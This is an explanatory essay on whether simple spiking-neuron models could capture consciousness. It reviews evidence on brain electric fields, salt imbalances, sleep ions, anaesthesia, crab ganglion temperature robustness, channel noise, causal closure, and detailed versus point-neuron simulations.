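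The same formula explains why transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held against the scalp, has obvious effects. The coil's magnetic field is no stronger than a scanner's, but it rises by about 1 tesla in a ten-thousandth of a second. In a region of radius 2 centimetres, this induces an electric field of about 100 V/m.

| Source | Approximate electric field in the brain | What people notice |
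|---|---|---|
| The brain's own activity | Usually below 5 V/m | Unknown |
| Lying still in a 10.5-tesla magnet | Almost none | Dizziness, metallic taste |
| Moving into a magnet at 1 tesla per second | 0.035 V/m | Dizziness |
| Weak alternating current through the scalp | Below 1 V/m | Tingling, flickering light |
| Magnetic stimulation with a coil | About 100 V/m | Muscle twitches, flashes of light |

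McFadden cites magnetic stimulation as evidence that fields influence thought, and describes the fields it produces as similar in strength to the brain's own, but on these figures they are at least 20 times stronger. They are strong enough to make neurons fire, so someone who thinks only spikes matter would also expect magnetic stimulation to change experience.

McFadden replies differently to the objection that everyday outside fields ought to disturb people's thoughts. He says these fields have the wrong strength and frequency to interact with brain waves, and that even strong ones are incoherent noise that can disrupt thoughts but not form them. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* also reports his argument that brain fluid conducts electricity well enough to keep external fields out. This is true of electric fields from outside the head. Magnetic fields pass through brain fluid almost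 unchanged, but a steady one should have little effect anyway, for the reasons above.

### Weak currents as a fairer test

A fair test would use electric fields with about the same strength and rhythm as the brain's own. Transcranial alternating current stimulation comes close. It passes a weak oscillating current between electrodes on the scalp. Hunt and MacIver report that in computer models of 401 people's heads, the resulting fields were in the same range as the brain's natural ones.

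In *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains single-neuron activity in the primate brain* (2019), Matthew Krause and colleagues applied such currents to awake monkeys while recording from single neurons. As in the slices, the currents changed the timing of spikes but not their rate. This shows that weak fields can affect neurons despite the other inputs in a working brain.

People who receive this stimulation stay awake and can still think and talk. Many feel tingling, and some see flickering light, mainly because current reaches the retina. Reported effects on memory and movement are hard to interpret. In *tACS motor system effects can be caused by transcutaneous stimulation of peripheral nerves* (2019), Boateng Asamoah and colleagues showed that the current can influence tremor by stimulating nerves in the skin. The effect shrank when they numbed the skin.

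If experience depended on the exact pattern of the brain's field, adding a foreign field of similar strength should noticeably distort experience. The lack of any striking distortion is some evidence against McFadden, but it isn't decisive, because a smooth field spread over much of the head differs from the fine-grained pattern that the brain produces. That pattern may still carry information despite the added field, just as a person can follow a conversation through background noise as loud as the speaker.

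A better experiment would cancel the brain's own field instead of adding another. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick did something like this with slices of ferret cortex in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). They first found that applied fields of about 0.5 V/m were enough to affect the slice's slow rhythm, a threshold that *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* also cites. They then applied a field that they continually adjusted according to the slice's activity. Reinforcing the slice's natural field made the rhythm more regular, and opposing it made the rhythm less regular.

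The natural field evidently contributed something, but the slice stayed active when the researchers opposed it. Nobody can yet cancel the fields throughout a person's brain and ask the person what has changed. So far, the evidence suggests that fields adjust the rhythm of neural signalling, but it doesn't establish whether they do anything more specific for experience.

### What happens when salts go wrong

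The sodium concentration in blood is normally 135 to 145 millimoles per litre. When it falls quickly, nausea tends to begin at around 125 to 130. Headache, lethargy and confusion are typical at 115 to 120, and seizures and coma become likely below that. A very rapid fall, as in a marathon runner who drinks too much water, can cause seizures at higher concentrations. Concentrations above about 160 can also cause confusion and coma.

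It is tempting to suppose that low sodium stops neurons from firing because sodium carries the spike. A short calculation suggests otherwise. The voltage at which an ion stops flowing through its open channels is, at body temperature and for sodium or potassium,

E = 26.7 mV × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)

If sodium outside the cells falls from 140 to 115, this voltage drops by about 5 millivolts, from roughly 65 to 60, and the neuron can still spike. The main danger is that water moves from the diluted fluid into the cells, which makes the brain swell when it has little room to expand inside the skull.

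How fast sodium falls matters because the brain adapts. Over a day or two, its cells get rid of potassium and other dissolved substances, which draws the extra water out again. Someone whose sodium has fallen slowly can be awake and talking at a level that would put a person in a coma if it were reached quickly. If doctors then restore the sodium too fast, the adapted cells shrink and the patient may suffer serious brain damage.

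A patient with a blood sodium of 120 mmol/L can be alert because the cells have corrected for most of the change, so the patient's alertness doesn't show that the brain can do without its salt balance. The same applies to anything else the body regulates. To test whether the brain needs a mechanism, an experimenter would have to disturb that mechanism by a known amount and prevent the body from compensating.

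The adaptation isn't perfect either. Benoit Renneboog and colleagues, in *Mild chronic hyponatremia is associated with falls, unsteadiness, and attention deficits* (2006), studied patients with chronically low sodium and no apparent symptoms. They walked less steadily than they did after treatment, and did worse on tests of attention. A mild imbalance can evidently change how well a mind works without anyone noticing. This is a problem for Herd's example if the aim is to reproduce exactly the same experience.

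Coma at very low sodium is also weak evidence for McLean's argument. A power cut stops any program a computer is running, even though the program isn't stored in the power supply. Similarly, very low sodium makes the brain swell and fail as a whole, so the coma cannot show that sodium levels encode any part of what a person sees or thinks.

### Ions that switch the brain between sleep and waking

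Salts affect consciousness within their normal range as well. In *Changes in the composition of brain interstitial ions control the sleep-wake cycle* (2016), Fengfei Ding and colleagues measured ions in the fluid between brain cells in mice. When the mice woke, potassium rose while calcium, magnesium and acidity fell. These changes reversed during sleep and under anaesthesia.

Potassium still rose when the team blocked all spikes in slices of cortex and added the chemicals that the brain releases on waking. Every spike releases potassium, but this result suggests that differences in firing don't fully explain the potassium difference between sleep and waking. In sleeping mice, giving the fluid around part of the cortex the ion mix of waking was enough to make the electrical activity there look like that of an awake animal. Changing the ions in the brain's fluid could also shift animals between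 sleep and waking.

A 10% change in potassium outside the cells shifts potassium's voltage by nearly 3 millivolts, according to the formula above. A neuron's resting voltage depends strongly on potassium, so this shift can affect the cell more than the fraction of a millivolt from a neighbour's field. A model that fixed the ion concentrations at their waking values could not reproduce falling asleep through changes in those concentrations.

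Simple models do omit this, and it concerns consciousness directly, but the omission is easy to repair. Ding and colleagues describe four quantities that change when the state of the whole cortex changes. Four slowly varying numbers would represent most of that, or four for each region if parts of the cortex differ. The ions behave like a regulating mechanism, because the same mix accompanies waking whether the animal is looking at food or at a predator.

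Potassium can also vary over shorter distances, and migraine may show the effect. In many people an attack begins with a shimmering zigzag that drifts across their view for about 20 minutes. The likely cause is a wave of disturbed ions, with very high potassium outside the cells, that moves through the visual cortex at about 3 millimetres per minute. This chemical disturbance determines where in the visual field a person sees the zigzag, so it affects what the person experiences, not only whether they have any experience.

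What the person sees still seems to depend on neurons. The potassium excites them at the front of the wave and silences them behind it, and the effect on vision depends on which part of the visual cortex the wave has reached. A model that included such an attack would need a potassium level for each small patch of cortex and a rule for how potassium spreads, which is more than four numbers but far less detail than tracking single ions.

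### The contrast with general anaesthesia

Anaesthetics abolish consciousness without causing general brain failure. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, mainly strengthens the action of GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory neurotransmitter, at one type of receptor. In *General anesthetic actions in vivo strongly attenuated by a point mutation in the GABA(A) receptor β3 subunit* (2003), Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed a single amino acid in that receptor in mice, which made the mice much less sensitive to propofol. The drug's effect on them must therefore have depended largely on this one part of the signalling between neurons, rather than on a diffuse change in the brain's chemistry.

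Under propofol the heart keeps beating, cells keep making ATP and many neurons still fire, but in a slow, broken rhythm, and distant brain areas no longer coordinate normally. Low sodium causes a coma only after it makes the brain swell, whereas a small dose of a drug that acts on synapses removes experience within a minute. We would expect this contrast if Herd is right that experience depends on the flow of information between neurons.

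Anaesthesia shows that disrupting neural signalling is enough to end experience, but not that preserving the signalling alone would be enough to keep it. Anaesthesia also alters the levels of potassium and the other ions, as Ding and colleagues found, and it changes the brain's electric rhythms, so a field theorist could cite the same evidence. McFadden lists the effect of anaesthetics on the field among the questions his theory hasn't answered. And a receptor that can switch experience off need not carry any of its content, any more than sodium does.

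## Whether ion channel differences, heat and noise carry anything the mind needs

McLean's list includes ion channel densities and temperature fluctuations, which both vary a good deal in healthy animals. Individual channels also open and close at random, which adds noise to every neuron's voltage. A modeller might be able to replace this variation with a fixed number or a random one. If neither works, the variation may carry something the mind needs.

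### A rhythm that many sets of channels can produce

Much of what biologists know about channel densities comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles crabs and lobsters use to chew and filter food. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, a pacemaker group fires a burst of spikes, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY, and the cycle repeats about once per second. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has long studied this circuit, partly because it is easy to tell whether it is working.

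Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and used five or six versions of each neuron, each with a different mix of channels. The combinations made 20,250,000 circuits. In 20% of them, the neurons fired in the right order. In 2.2%, fifteen features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, all fell within the range the team had recorded in 99 lobsters. These circuits had little else in common. Every version of every neuron appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum.

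In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. But measurements in real animals are consistent with the models. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) reports that channel properties in the same identified neuron differ two- to sixfold from one animal to another.

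Healthy crabs differ widely in their channel densities, so the rhythm must not need exact ones. A simulation of a crab's ganglion could presumably use different densities from the crab's own and still produce the rhythm. This supports Herd's view that a model can get a circuit's function right without copying its molecular details.

But the same work shows that channel densities matter. Almost 98% of the model circuits failed to match the lobsters, so the values have to suit one another. Marder also describes 164 model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, although their sodium and potassium channel densities varied considerably. A neuron built from their average densities fired three spikes per burst. This gives some support to McLean's doubts about averaging, although he was concerned with fluctuations within one brain and this is an average over different neurons.

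*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that models of the pyloric circuit tolerate errors in their connections better than errors in their channels. This is awkward for models that keep a circuit's connections but drop its channels. However, a crab needs suitable channels because it uses them to make the rhythm, and a model may not need them. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes networks of much simpler units, without ion channels, that also produce the rhythm. Many settings worked in these networks too, and seven of the fifteen parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values.

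### What happens when the crab gets warmer

Heat speeds up nearly every process in a cell, but by different amounts. Biologists describe the effect with Q₁₀, the factor by which a rate increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If two ion channels that work together have different Q₁₀s, warming should upset their timing.

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) tested this on the crab *Cancer borealis*, which can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single summer day. They warmed seven dissected nervous systems from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron still started and stopped firing at almost the same point in the cycle, even though some of the currents had Q₁₀s of 3 or more. The timing probably survived because heat strengthens both a current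 that makes the LP neuron fire sooner after inhibition and one that makes it fire later.

Not every mix of channels gives this stability. Tang and colleagues also simulated 1,270 pacemaker neurons with different channel densities. All of them fired in bursts at 23.5 °C, but only 60.5% kept bursting and sped up steadily over the whole temperature range. Blocking a single type of channel can also change when a neuron fires. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked one type with caesium, and the LP neuron fired earlier in the cycle, and earlier still as the temperature rose.

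The rhythm breaks down with enough heat. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, show a ganglion that worked normally at 11 °C, lost its rhythm at 31 °C and recovered when they cooled it. Ganglia that behaved alike at moderate temperatures failed in different ways, as we would expect if their channels differed. The crabs' history also mattered, since those caught after the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012 kept their rhythm until 36 or 37 °C.

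In these crabs, a description of the spikes alone lacks causal closure. Two crabs can have the same spike pattern at 11 °C and different patterns at 31 °C, so someone who knew only the spikes at 11 °C could not predict the effect of heat. Marder speculates that people with epilepsy or multiple sclerosis, many of whom get worse in the heat, may also be closer to a breakdown that stays hidden under normal conditions. A simulation tuned to match someone's brain on an ordinary day might therefore respond wrongly to a fever.

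Adding ion channel differences to a simple model may take fairly little storage. Channel densities usually change slowly, so a model can store them as fixed numbers. Twenty for each of 10¹¹ neurons would make 2 × 10¹² numbers, or 0.2% of the 10¹⁵ parameters that McLean allows for a model of spikes alone. The total would be higher if densities varied between a neuron's branches in ways that matter, and measuring them in a living person would be much harder than storing them.

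None of this gives us much direct evidence about experience. The ganglion controls a stomach, and nobody knows whether any experience depends on it. A rhythm that repeats every second is also easier to keep stable than a train of thought. Two circuits that match on fifteen measurements of burst timing might still differ in some way that would matter if they were part of a mind.

### Variation between neighbouring neurons

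Mammals provide some evidence that the variation itself is useful. *Heterogeneity of voltage gated sodium current density between neurons decorrelates spiking* reports that neurons of the same type in normal mice differ in how much sodium current they carry. These differences are smaller in mice without the gene *Scn1b*. The differences make neurons less likely to fire at the same time, and too much synchrony is a feature of seizures.

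Something similar may happen in people. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reviews recordings from surgically removed brain tissue. On average, neurons from people with and without epilepsy had about the same electrical properties. The review proposes that reduced variation around the average could explain how abnormal activity arises.

A model that gave every neuron of a type the same average properties could therefore synchronize too easily. Giving each neuron slightly different values for these properties, drawn at random from the right range, might fix this. The modeller would need to know how much neurons vary, but not necessarily which neuron has which values.

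### Random channels and one extra spike

Because heat jostles each ion channel open and shut at random, the voltage sets only the probability that it is open. If a patch of membrane has N channels, each open with probability p and independent of the rest, then on average N × p are open, and the typical deviation from this average is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

If each channel has a 50% chance of being open, a patch of 10,000 channels has 5,000 open, give or take 50, or 1%. A patch of 100 channels has 50 open, give or take 5, or 10%. The original Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe only the average, so they are more accurate for larger patches.

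*Noise in the nervous system* (Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, 2008) describes how channel noise makes the timing of spikes vary, especially in thin axons, where a few channels can change the voltage substantially. In an axon less than about 0.1 micrometres across, channels opening by chance would set off so many false spikes that the axon would be useless for signalling. This noise seems to have been a problem that nervous systems evolved to handle. According to the review, they counteract noise by averaging over many signals and by using prior knowledge of which signals are likely, although noise can sometimes help a weak signal cross a threshold.

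In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated from experiments on anaesthetised rats that one extra spike in a cortical neuron causes about 28 further spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would add more than 20,000 spikes. Inhibition prevents total activity from growing this way, but if one channel can alter one spike, the exact pattern of spikes in the area would soon be different.

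London and colleagues took this sensitivity as evidence that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, although the growth of a tiny physical difference into a large one seems at first to help McLean. They reasoned that such sensitivity must fill the cortex with random variation, and that a brain that still works reliably cannot depend on the exact time of every spike. Their conclusion may not hold everywhere, since the timing of spikes relative to the local rhythm seems to matter for memory in the hippocampus. But it is hard to see how the brain could reliably use details that one stray spike would scramble.

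### Brain temperature and single photons

Brain temperature varies more widely than the 38 to 39 °C supposed in McLean's example. *A daily temperature rhythm in the human brain predicts survival* reports measurements in 40 healthy adults, scanned in the morning, afternoon and late evening. Their brain temperatures averaged 38.5 °C and ranged from 36.1 to 40.9 °C. In *Healthy human brains have a daily heatwave*, Rzechorzek and O'Neill (2023) criticise the old assumption that brain temperature is static, uniform and equal to core body temperature.

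With a Q₁₀ between 2 and 3, a rise of one degree speeds up a process by 7 to 12%. That is far more than the error we might expect from neglecting a single mechanism, yet healthy people are conscious throughout the day and notice nothing odd. So ordinary changes in temperature don't determine whether someone has experiences, though they might well affect alertness or speed of thought. A model could include these slow changes by using a few temperatures, much as it could for salts.

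Showell's counterexample, that people can see single photons, has good experimental support. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues asked three volunteers in the dark which of two moments had contained a photon. The volunteers were right in 51.6% of all the trials with a photon, barely better than guessing. When they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance.

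A photon triggers a rod cell in the eye by changing the shape of one molecule of rhodopsin, the cell's light-sensitive pigment. Heat occasionally causes the same change in total darkness, about once every few minutes in each rod of a primate's eye, and the rod responds in the same way. Retinal circuits filter out most of these false signals. When one gets through, a random molecular event might well affect what a person seems to see. A simulation could include this effect without tracking every rhodopsin molecule, by using a random number generator to produce false signals at the right average rate.

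### The debate between Byrnes and McLean

Byrnes thought that McLean's argument relied far too heavily on randomness of this sort. He described a building manager who tosses a coin and sets the thermostat to 20 °C for heads or 20.1 °C for tails, while Byrnes works upstairs, unaware of the toss. The temperature difference affects his brain slightly, so a few synapses release neurotransmitter in one case but not in the other. These differences grow until he has a different train of thought, and perhaps makes a different decision about something he was unsure of. Byrnes said that it is still his mind and his consciousness in both cases.

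Byrnes suspected that McLean was demanding a simulation that would think exactly the same thoughts in exactly the same order forever. No practical simulation could do that, and he doubted that computational functionalists claim otherwise. McLean replied that this was basically the claim he was arguing against, though he thought his arguments also counted against weaker versions. London and colleagues' result makes the strict claim look hopeless, but this has little to do with software or hardware, since even a second copy of the same living brain would soon diverge from the first.

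The discussion continued under *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, where Byrnes used the example of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to estimate an average over more possibilities than a computer could check one by one. The program takes a long random walk among the possibilities. At each step it proposes a random move, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on more likely possibilities. The average over the possibilities it visits approaches the right answer.

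Suppose an MCMC program is estimating a number whose true value is 8.00. It might give 7.98 with one stream of random numbers and 8.01 with another. Byrnes imagined taking the random numbers from a wind gauge attached to the computer. Reproducing that exact run would require an extremely accurate simulation of the atmosphere. But the wind is not part of the algorithm, and the computer is clearly running MCMC at a level well above atoms. He thought thermal noise in the brain was likewise not part of the brain's algorithm.

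McLean answered that he did not object to random noise, but worried about signals from smaller scales that are "systematic rather than random". He would count the average of the fluctuations as part of the program if a modeller could safely average them. Byrnes pointed out that this test fails for MCMC. If a programmer replaces random numbers between 0 and 1 with their average, 0.5, the walk no longer explores anything and the program might return a wrong answer, such as 942. The noise is necessary, but any good source of it will do. McLean accepted the counterexample.

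McLean then made his own comparison, between an MCMC program's random seed, which is the number that starts its stream of random numbers, and a function f that the program calls many times as it runs. A description of the program that leaves out the seed is still useful because it predicts the answer to within a small error, while one that leaves out f predicts very little. McLean conceded that his argument is weak if the mind's program depends on biophysics only as MCMC depends on its seed, but said it is stronger if the dependence is like that of MCMC on f.

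This is a much better question than whether a simulation can reproduce every thought in order, but it changes the target of the argument. A program with a different seed doesn't meet McLean's formal definition of a simulation. He can keep that definition and win easily, or adopt the comparison with f and have to show that some biophysical detail plays that part.

Byrnes' example of an accidental link between "banana" and "Red Army" shows that even the distinction between systematic and random isn't quite right. The link is a lasting feature of his wiring, so it isn't noise, and a simulation without it would be less causally closed. Yet the omission would not matter to him. Another commenter suggested replacing "causal closure" with "abstraction adequacy", meaning that a description captures all the relevant features. That avoids this problem, but people can still disagree about which features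 are relevant.

In the same discussion, one participant thought the randomness was a distraction, and that the important question was whether anything outside the neuron doctrine does significant computation. But Byrnes wanted a broader version, since he thinks people could understand the brain's algorithm even where it doesn't run on spikes. On that view, even a systematic signal in the brain's heat would only be one more thing to understand and write into the program.

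### Predicting events and matching their statistics

McLean counts a program as closed if a fixed temperature or random variation will do, so only patterned heat would help his argument.

Rosas and colleagues give closure an exact form. Let X be the full, detailed history of a system, and let Z be a coarser description derived from it, such as a record of which neurons fire. Z is informationally closed if

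I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The equation means that someone who knows only Z's past can predict its future as well as someone who also knows the state of every molecule.

Their version of causal closure compares two ways of grouping the past. The first groups detailed histories of X together if they give the same probabilities for the future of Z. The second does the same with histories of Z alone. If the two sets of groups match one to one, every difference that matters to Z's future already shows up in Z's history.

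The gap between the two sides of the equation measures how far a description is from closed, but harmless noise can make the gap large. Suppose a neuron has a 50% chance of firing in the next millisecond whatever its earlier spikes were, but the present positions of the molecules in its membrane determine whether it fires. The earlier spikes then give 0 bits of information about whether it will fire, and the molecular positions give 1 bit, which is the largest gap possible for a yes-or-no event. Yet a program that tossed a fair coin instead of tracking the molecules would make the neuron fire with the right probability.

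So the equation does not by itself separate random heat from patterned heat. It tests whether a description predicts the actual course of events. Whether a model makes each course of events as probable as the brain does is another matter, and needs another measure. A commenter on McLean's later post proposed the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ p(z) · log₂[p(z) / q(z)]

where p(z) is the probability that the brain follows a particular course z, q(z) is the probability that the model does, and the sum runs over every possible course. It is zero when the probabilities agree. In the example of the neuron, a fair coin scores zero, and a coin that makes it fire 60% of the time scores about 0.03 bits. The two standards come apart whenever chance events inside the system affect what it does next. A weather forecast and a description of the climate differ in the same way, and a climate model can be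 excellent even though it has no idea whether it will rain next Tuesday.

Matching statistics can still be too lenient a test if the statistics are the wrong ones. Suppose a pattern of molecules in a woman's brain stored the name of her childhood dog, and nothing about her connections or spikes revealed it. A model that picked a name at random, in proportion to how common each name is, could match the population perfectly and still be wrong about her. The model has to match the probabilities of the particular brain, and it cannot use a random number in place of a detail that makes a lasting and reliable difference to that brain.

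They also have to hold under new conditions. Marder's crabs would match one another well at 11 °C but badly at 31 °C. Rosas and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure guarantees what will happen under intervention only if the investigator observes the whole system. Otherwise, it is a best guess from the available data. They found software-like levels in several computer models, including neural networks that store and retrieve memories, but they could inspect every variable in those models, which nobody can do in a brain.

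Closure also isn't enough to identify a mind. Rosas and colleagues point out that a stream of pure noise satisfies their definition of closure, because nothing else in the system helps to predict it, but the stream computes nothing. A closed description of the brain would still have to encode the experience, as McLean requires.

### Whether patterns of heat could carry content

McLean raised patterned heat for the sake of argument and cited no evidence for it. A convincing demonstration that the pattern matters would show that a model with the right average temperature and the right amount of random variation fails at something the brain does reliably, and that adding the real pattern of heat corrects the failure.

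Local heating can change behaviour. Owen, Liu and Kreitzer (2019), in *Thermal constraints on in vivo optogenetic manipulations*, shone light into the brains of mice whose neurons had no special sensitivity to it. The light warmed the tissue modestly, which reduced firing in several regions, including the striatum, where it also biased the direction in which the mice turned. A model with one fixed temperature would have missed this effect. But the heat came from the experimenters, so the result does not show that the brain uses warmth to carry information.

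The physics makes that use unlikely, at least for the details of what someone sees or thinks. Heat spreads over a distance L in a time of roughly

L² / D

where D is about 0.14 square millimetres per second in watery tissue. A difference in temperature between points 10 micrometres apart, about the width of a cell body, fades in less than a thousandth of a second. A difference across a millimetre lasts several seconds, but it covers tens of thousands of neurons. Warming is also slow. Even if no blood carried heat away, the brain's normal energy use would raise its temperature by only about 0.003 °C per second, and a change of that size alters the speed of most cell processes by about 0.03%. Heat patterns that are fine enough to distinguish a face from a teacup disappear almost at once, and those that last are too coarse.

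This argument applies only to temperature, and another small-scale feature, the density of ion channels, does carry a lasting pattern. In simulations by Prinz and colleagues, densities chosen independently at random usually fail, so neither averages nor random numbers can safely replace a real neuron's values. *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* describes part of that pattern. Neurons with very different numbers of channels can behave alike if the ratios between channel types stay the same, although they then respond differently to synaptic input.

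That is the kind of systematic dependence McLean was looking for, but it is mild. The ratios last much longer than a thought, and a rule for how neurons adjust their channels towards a target level of activity might reproduce many of them. His argument requires a pattern that a simulation cannot store as a modest list of numbers or generate from a rule.

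## How well simple neuron models work and what more detail would cost

In a comment on McLean's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that McLean must show both that a mechanism matters and that simulating it would take a lot of computation. Hatfield-Dodds expected that a computer on Earth could simulate enough of the secondary mechanisms, in simplified form, for a simulated person to behave normally, and he thought that would probably be sufficient for consciousness too. McLean replied with his regress argument, that each added mechanism brings in others.

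Neither of them estimated how much computation any mechanism would need. But researchers have modeled the same piece of brain in more and less detail and compared the results, and others have estimated how much computation each level of detail needs.

### One patch of mouse cortex, built twice

The most direct comparison comes from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. It built two versions of a model of the mouse primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, each with about 230,000 neurons. The team took the cell types, connection probabilities and synapse strengths from large experimental surveys and earlier publications (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020, *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits*).

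One version has about 51,000 many-compartment neurons with branches traced from real cells, and simpler cells surround them (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018, *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model*). The other version uses only integrate-and-fire point neurons with a few extra terms. The team fitted both kinds of neuron to the same recordings (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019, *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*).

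Both versions can take films as input. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes 17,400 filters that stand in for the cells between the eye and the cortex and turn any film into trains of spikes. The modellers could therefore use the films that awake mice had watched while electrodes recorded from their visual cortex.

The full results appeared in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020). With identical wiring, the two versions performed similarly on the distribution of firing rates across cells, so the simple neurons were good enough for that measure.

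The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the team tuned both networks towards the same recordings, which would have brought them closer together anyway. Two networks can also have the same spread of firing rates but differ in spike timing. The detailed neurons had voltage-sensitive channels only in the cell body, so their dendrites carried signals passively. The comparison therefore suggests that the shape of dendrites has little effect on firing rates, but it didn't test whether active dendrites affect them.

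*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022) trained a version of this simple kind of network with 51,978 point neurons. It solved several visual tasks and coped well with noise. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues, 2024) matched a wide range of anatomical and functional measurements with a network of spiking neurons.

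### Copying a single neuron

The best evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to model concerns their dendrites. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a very detailed computer model of one large pyramidal neuron with active dendrites. They gave it random input at its synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict it accurately.

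*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports results for an earlier version of this work. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty. These channels at synapses open properly only if neurotransmitter binds to them while the local voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce each other. When the team removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could copy it.

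So one molecular property of the synapse made the neuron far harder to copy, much as McLean would expect. But the size of the network measures only how hard it is for that type of network to imitate the neuron. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict the hurricane.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the earlier seven-layer network had millions. Their unit has slowly fading internal memories and a layer of branch-like groups of inputs. If each parameter takes two operations per millisecond, 10¹¹ of these neurons would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, while the seven-layer network would need a thousand times as many, about 2 × 10²¹.

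Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat neurons. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues applied a similar method in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024) and found that human neurons are more complex, partly because their dendrites are larger. All of these studies copy a computer model of a neuron rather than a living one. Nobody can yet record the thousands of inputs that reach a living neuron's branches together with its output, so it is unclear how closely the detailed model matches a living neuron.

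### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The details of single neurons might matter less if a brain's wiring largely determines what it does. Philip Shiu and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They took the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire equation and settings. Each neuron excited or inhibited its targets depending on its predicted neurotransmitter. A connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses, so the team had only one number to tune, the effect of a single synapse.

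They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the spikes to the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, which the fly uses to feed. In real flies, they used light to activate or silence the neurons the model had identified. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that the fly needs to start feeding, and it also worked for a circuit that makes the fly clean its antennae. About 90% of the predictions they tested were right.

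That is a remarkable success for a model without ion channels, glia, dendrites or any chemistry. But feeding and grooming are reflexes in which a signal passes from the senses to the muscles in a few steps. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, and they can't represent hunger, which makes a real fly react more readily to sugar.

Where the properties of the cells do matter, a modeller may be able to infer them. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave a simple network the wiring of 64 cell types and estimated the unknown cell properties by training the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

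Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined how far this approach might extend in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They simulated pairs of networks with identical connections but different cell properties, and found that the two often behaved quite differently, so a wiring diagram alone may be a poor guide to a brain's activity. But recordings from a small subset of neurons in one network were enough to make the other behave like it. This favours Herd, because it suggests that a modeller could capture the effect of much missing biology by adjusting a few numbers for each cell, without simulating the chemistry. The result doesn't establish this, because both networks in each pair were simple, and a real brain may differ from a simple network in ways that no adjustment can correct.

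### Signals that do not follow the worm's wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and watched calcium levels in the others to see which responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that the signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted.

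Part of the difference came from chemicals released outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, which drift through the tissue and affect any cell with the right receptor. When the team repeated the experiment in mutant worms defective in this kind of release, some signals disappeared. Many of the lost signals had linked neurons with no direct connection, and some had acted in less than a second. The team's measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

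This is some of the best evidence McLean could cite. A signal that one particular neuron sends to another within a second acts much more like a tuning dial than a volume control, and a model based only on the wiring diagram leaves it out.

Including the peptide signal need not make a model much harder to run, because the model can treat it as one more connection, with its own strength and delay. The worm's 302 neurons have only 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way links, so storing an extra number for each takes very little memory. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used data on gene activity to map possible peptide links. A human brain has about 10²² possible links, far too many to store, but a peptide acts mostly on cells that it can reach by diffusion and that have its receptor.

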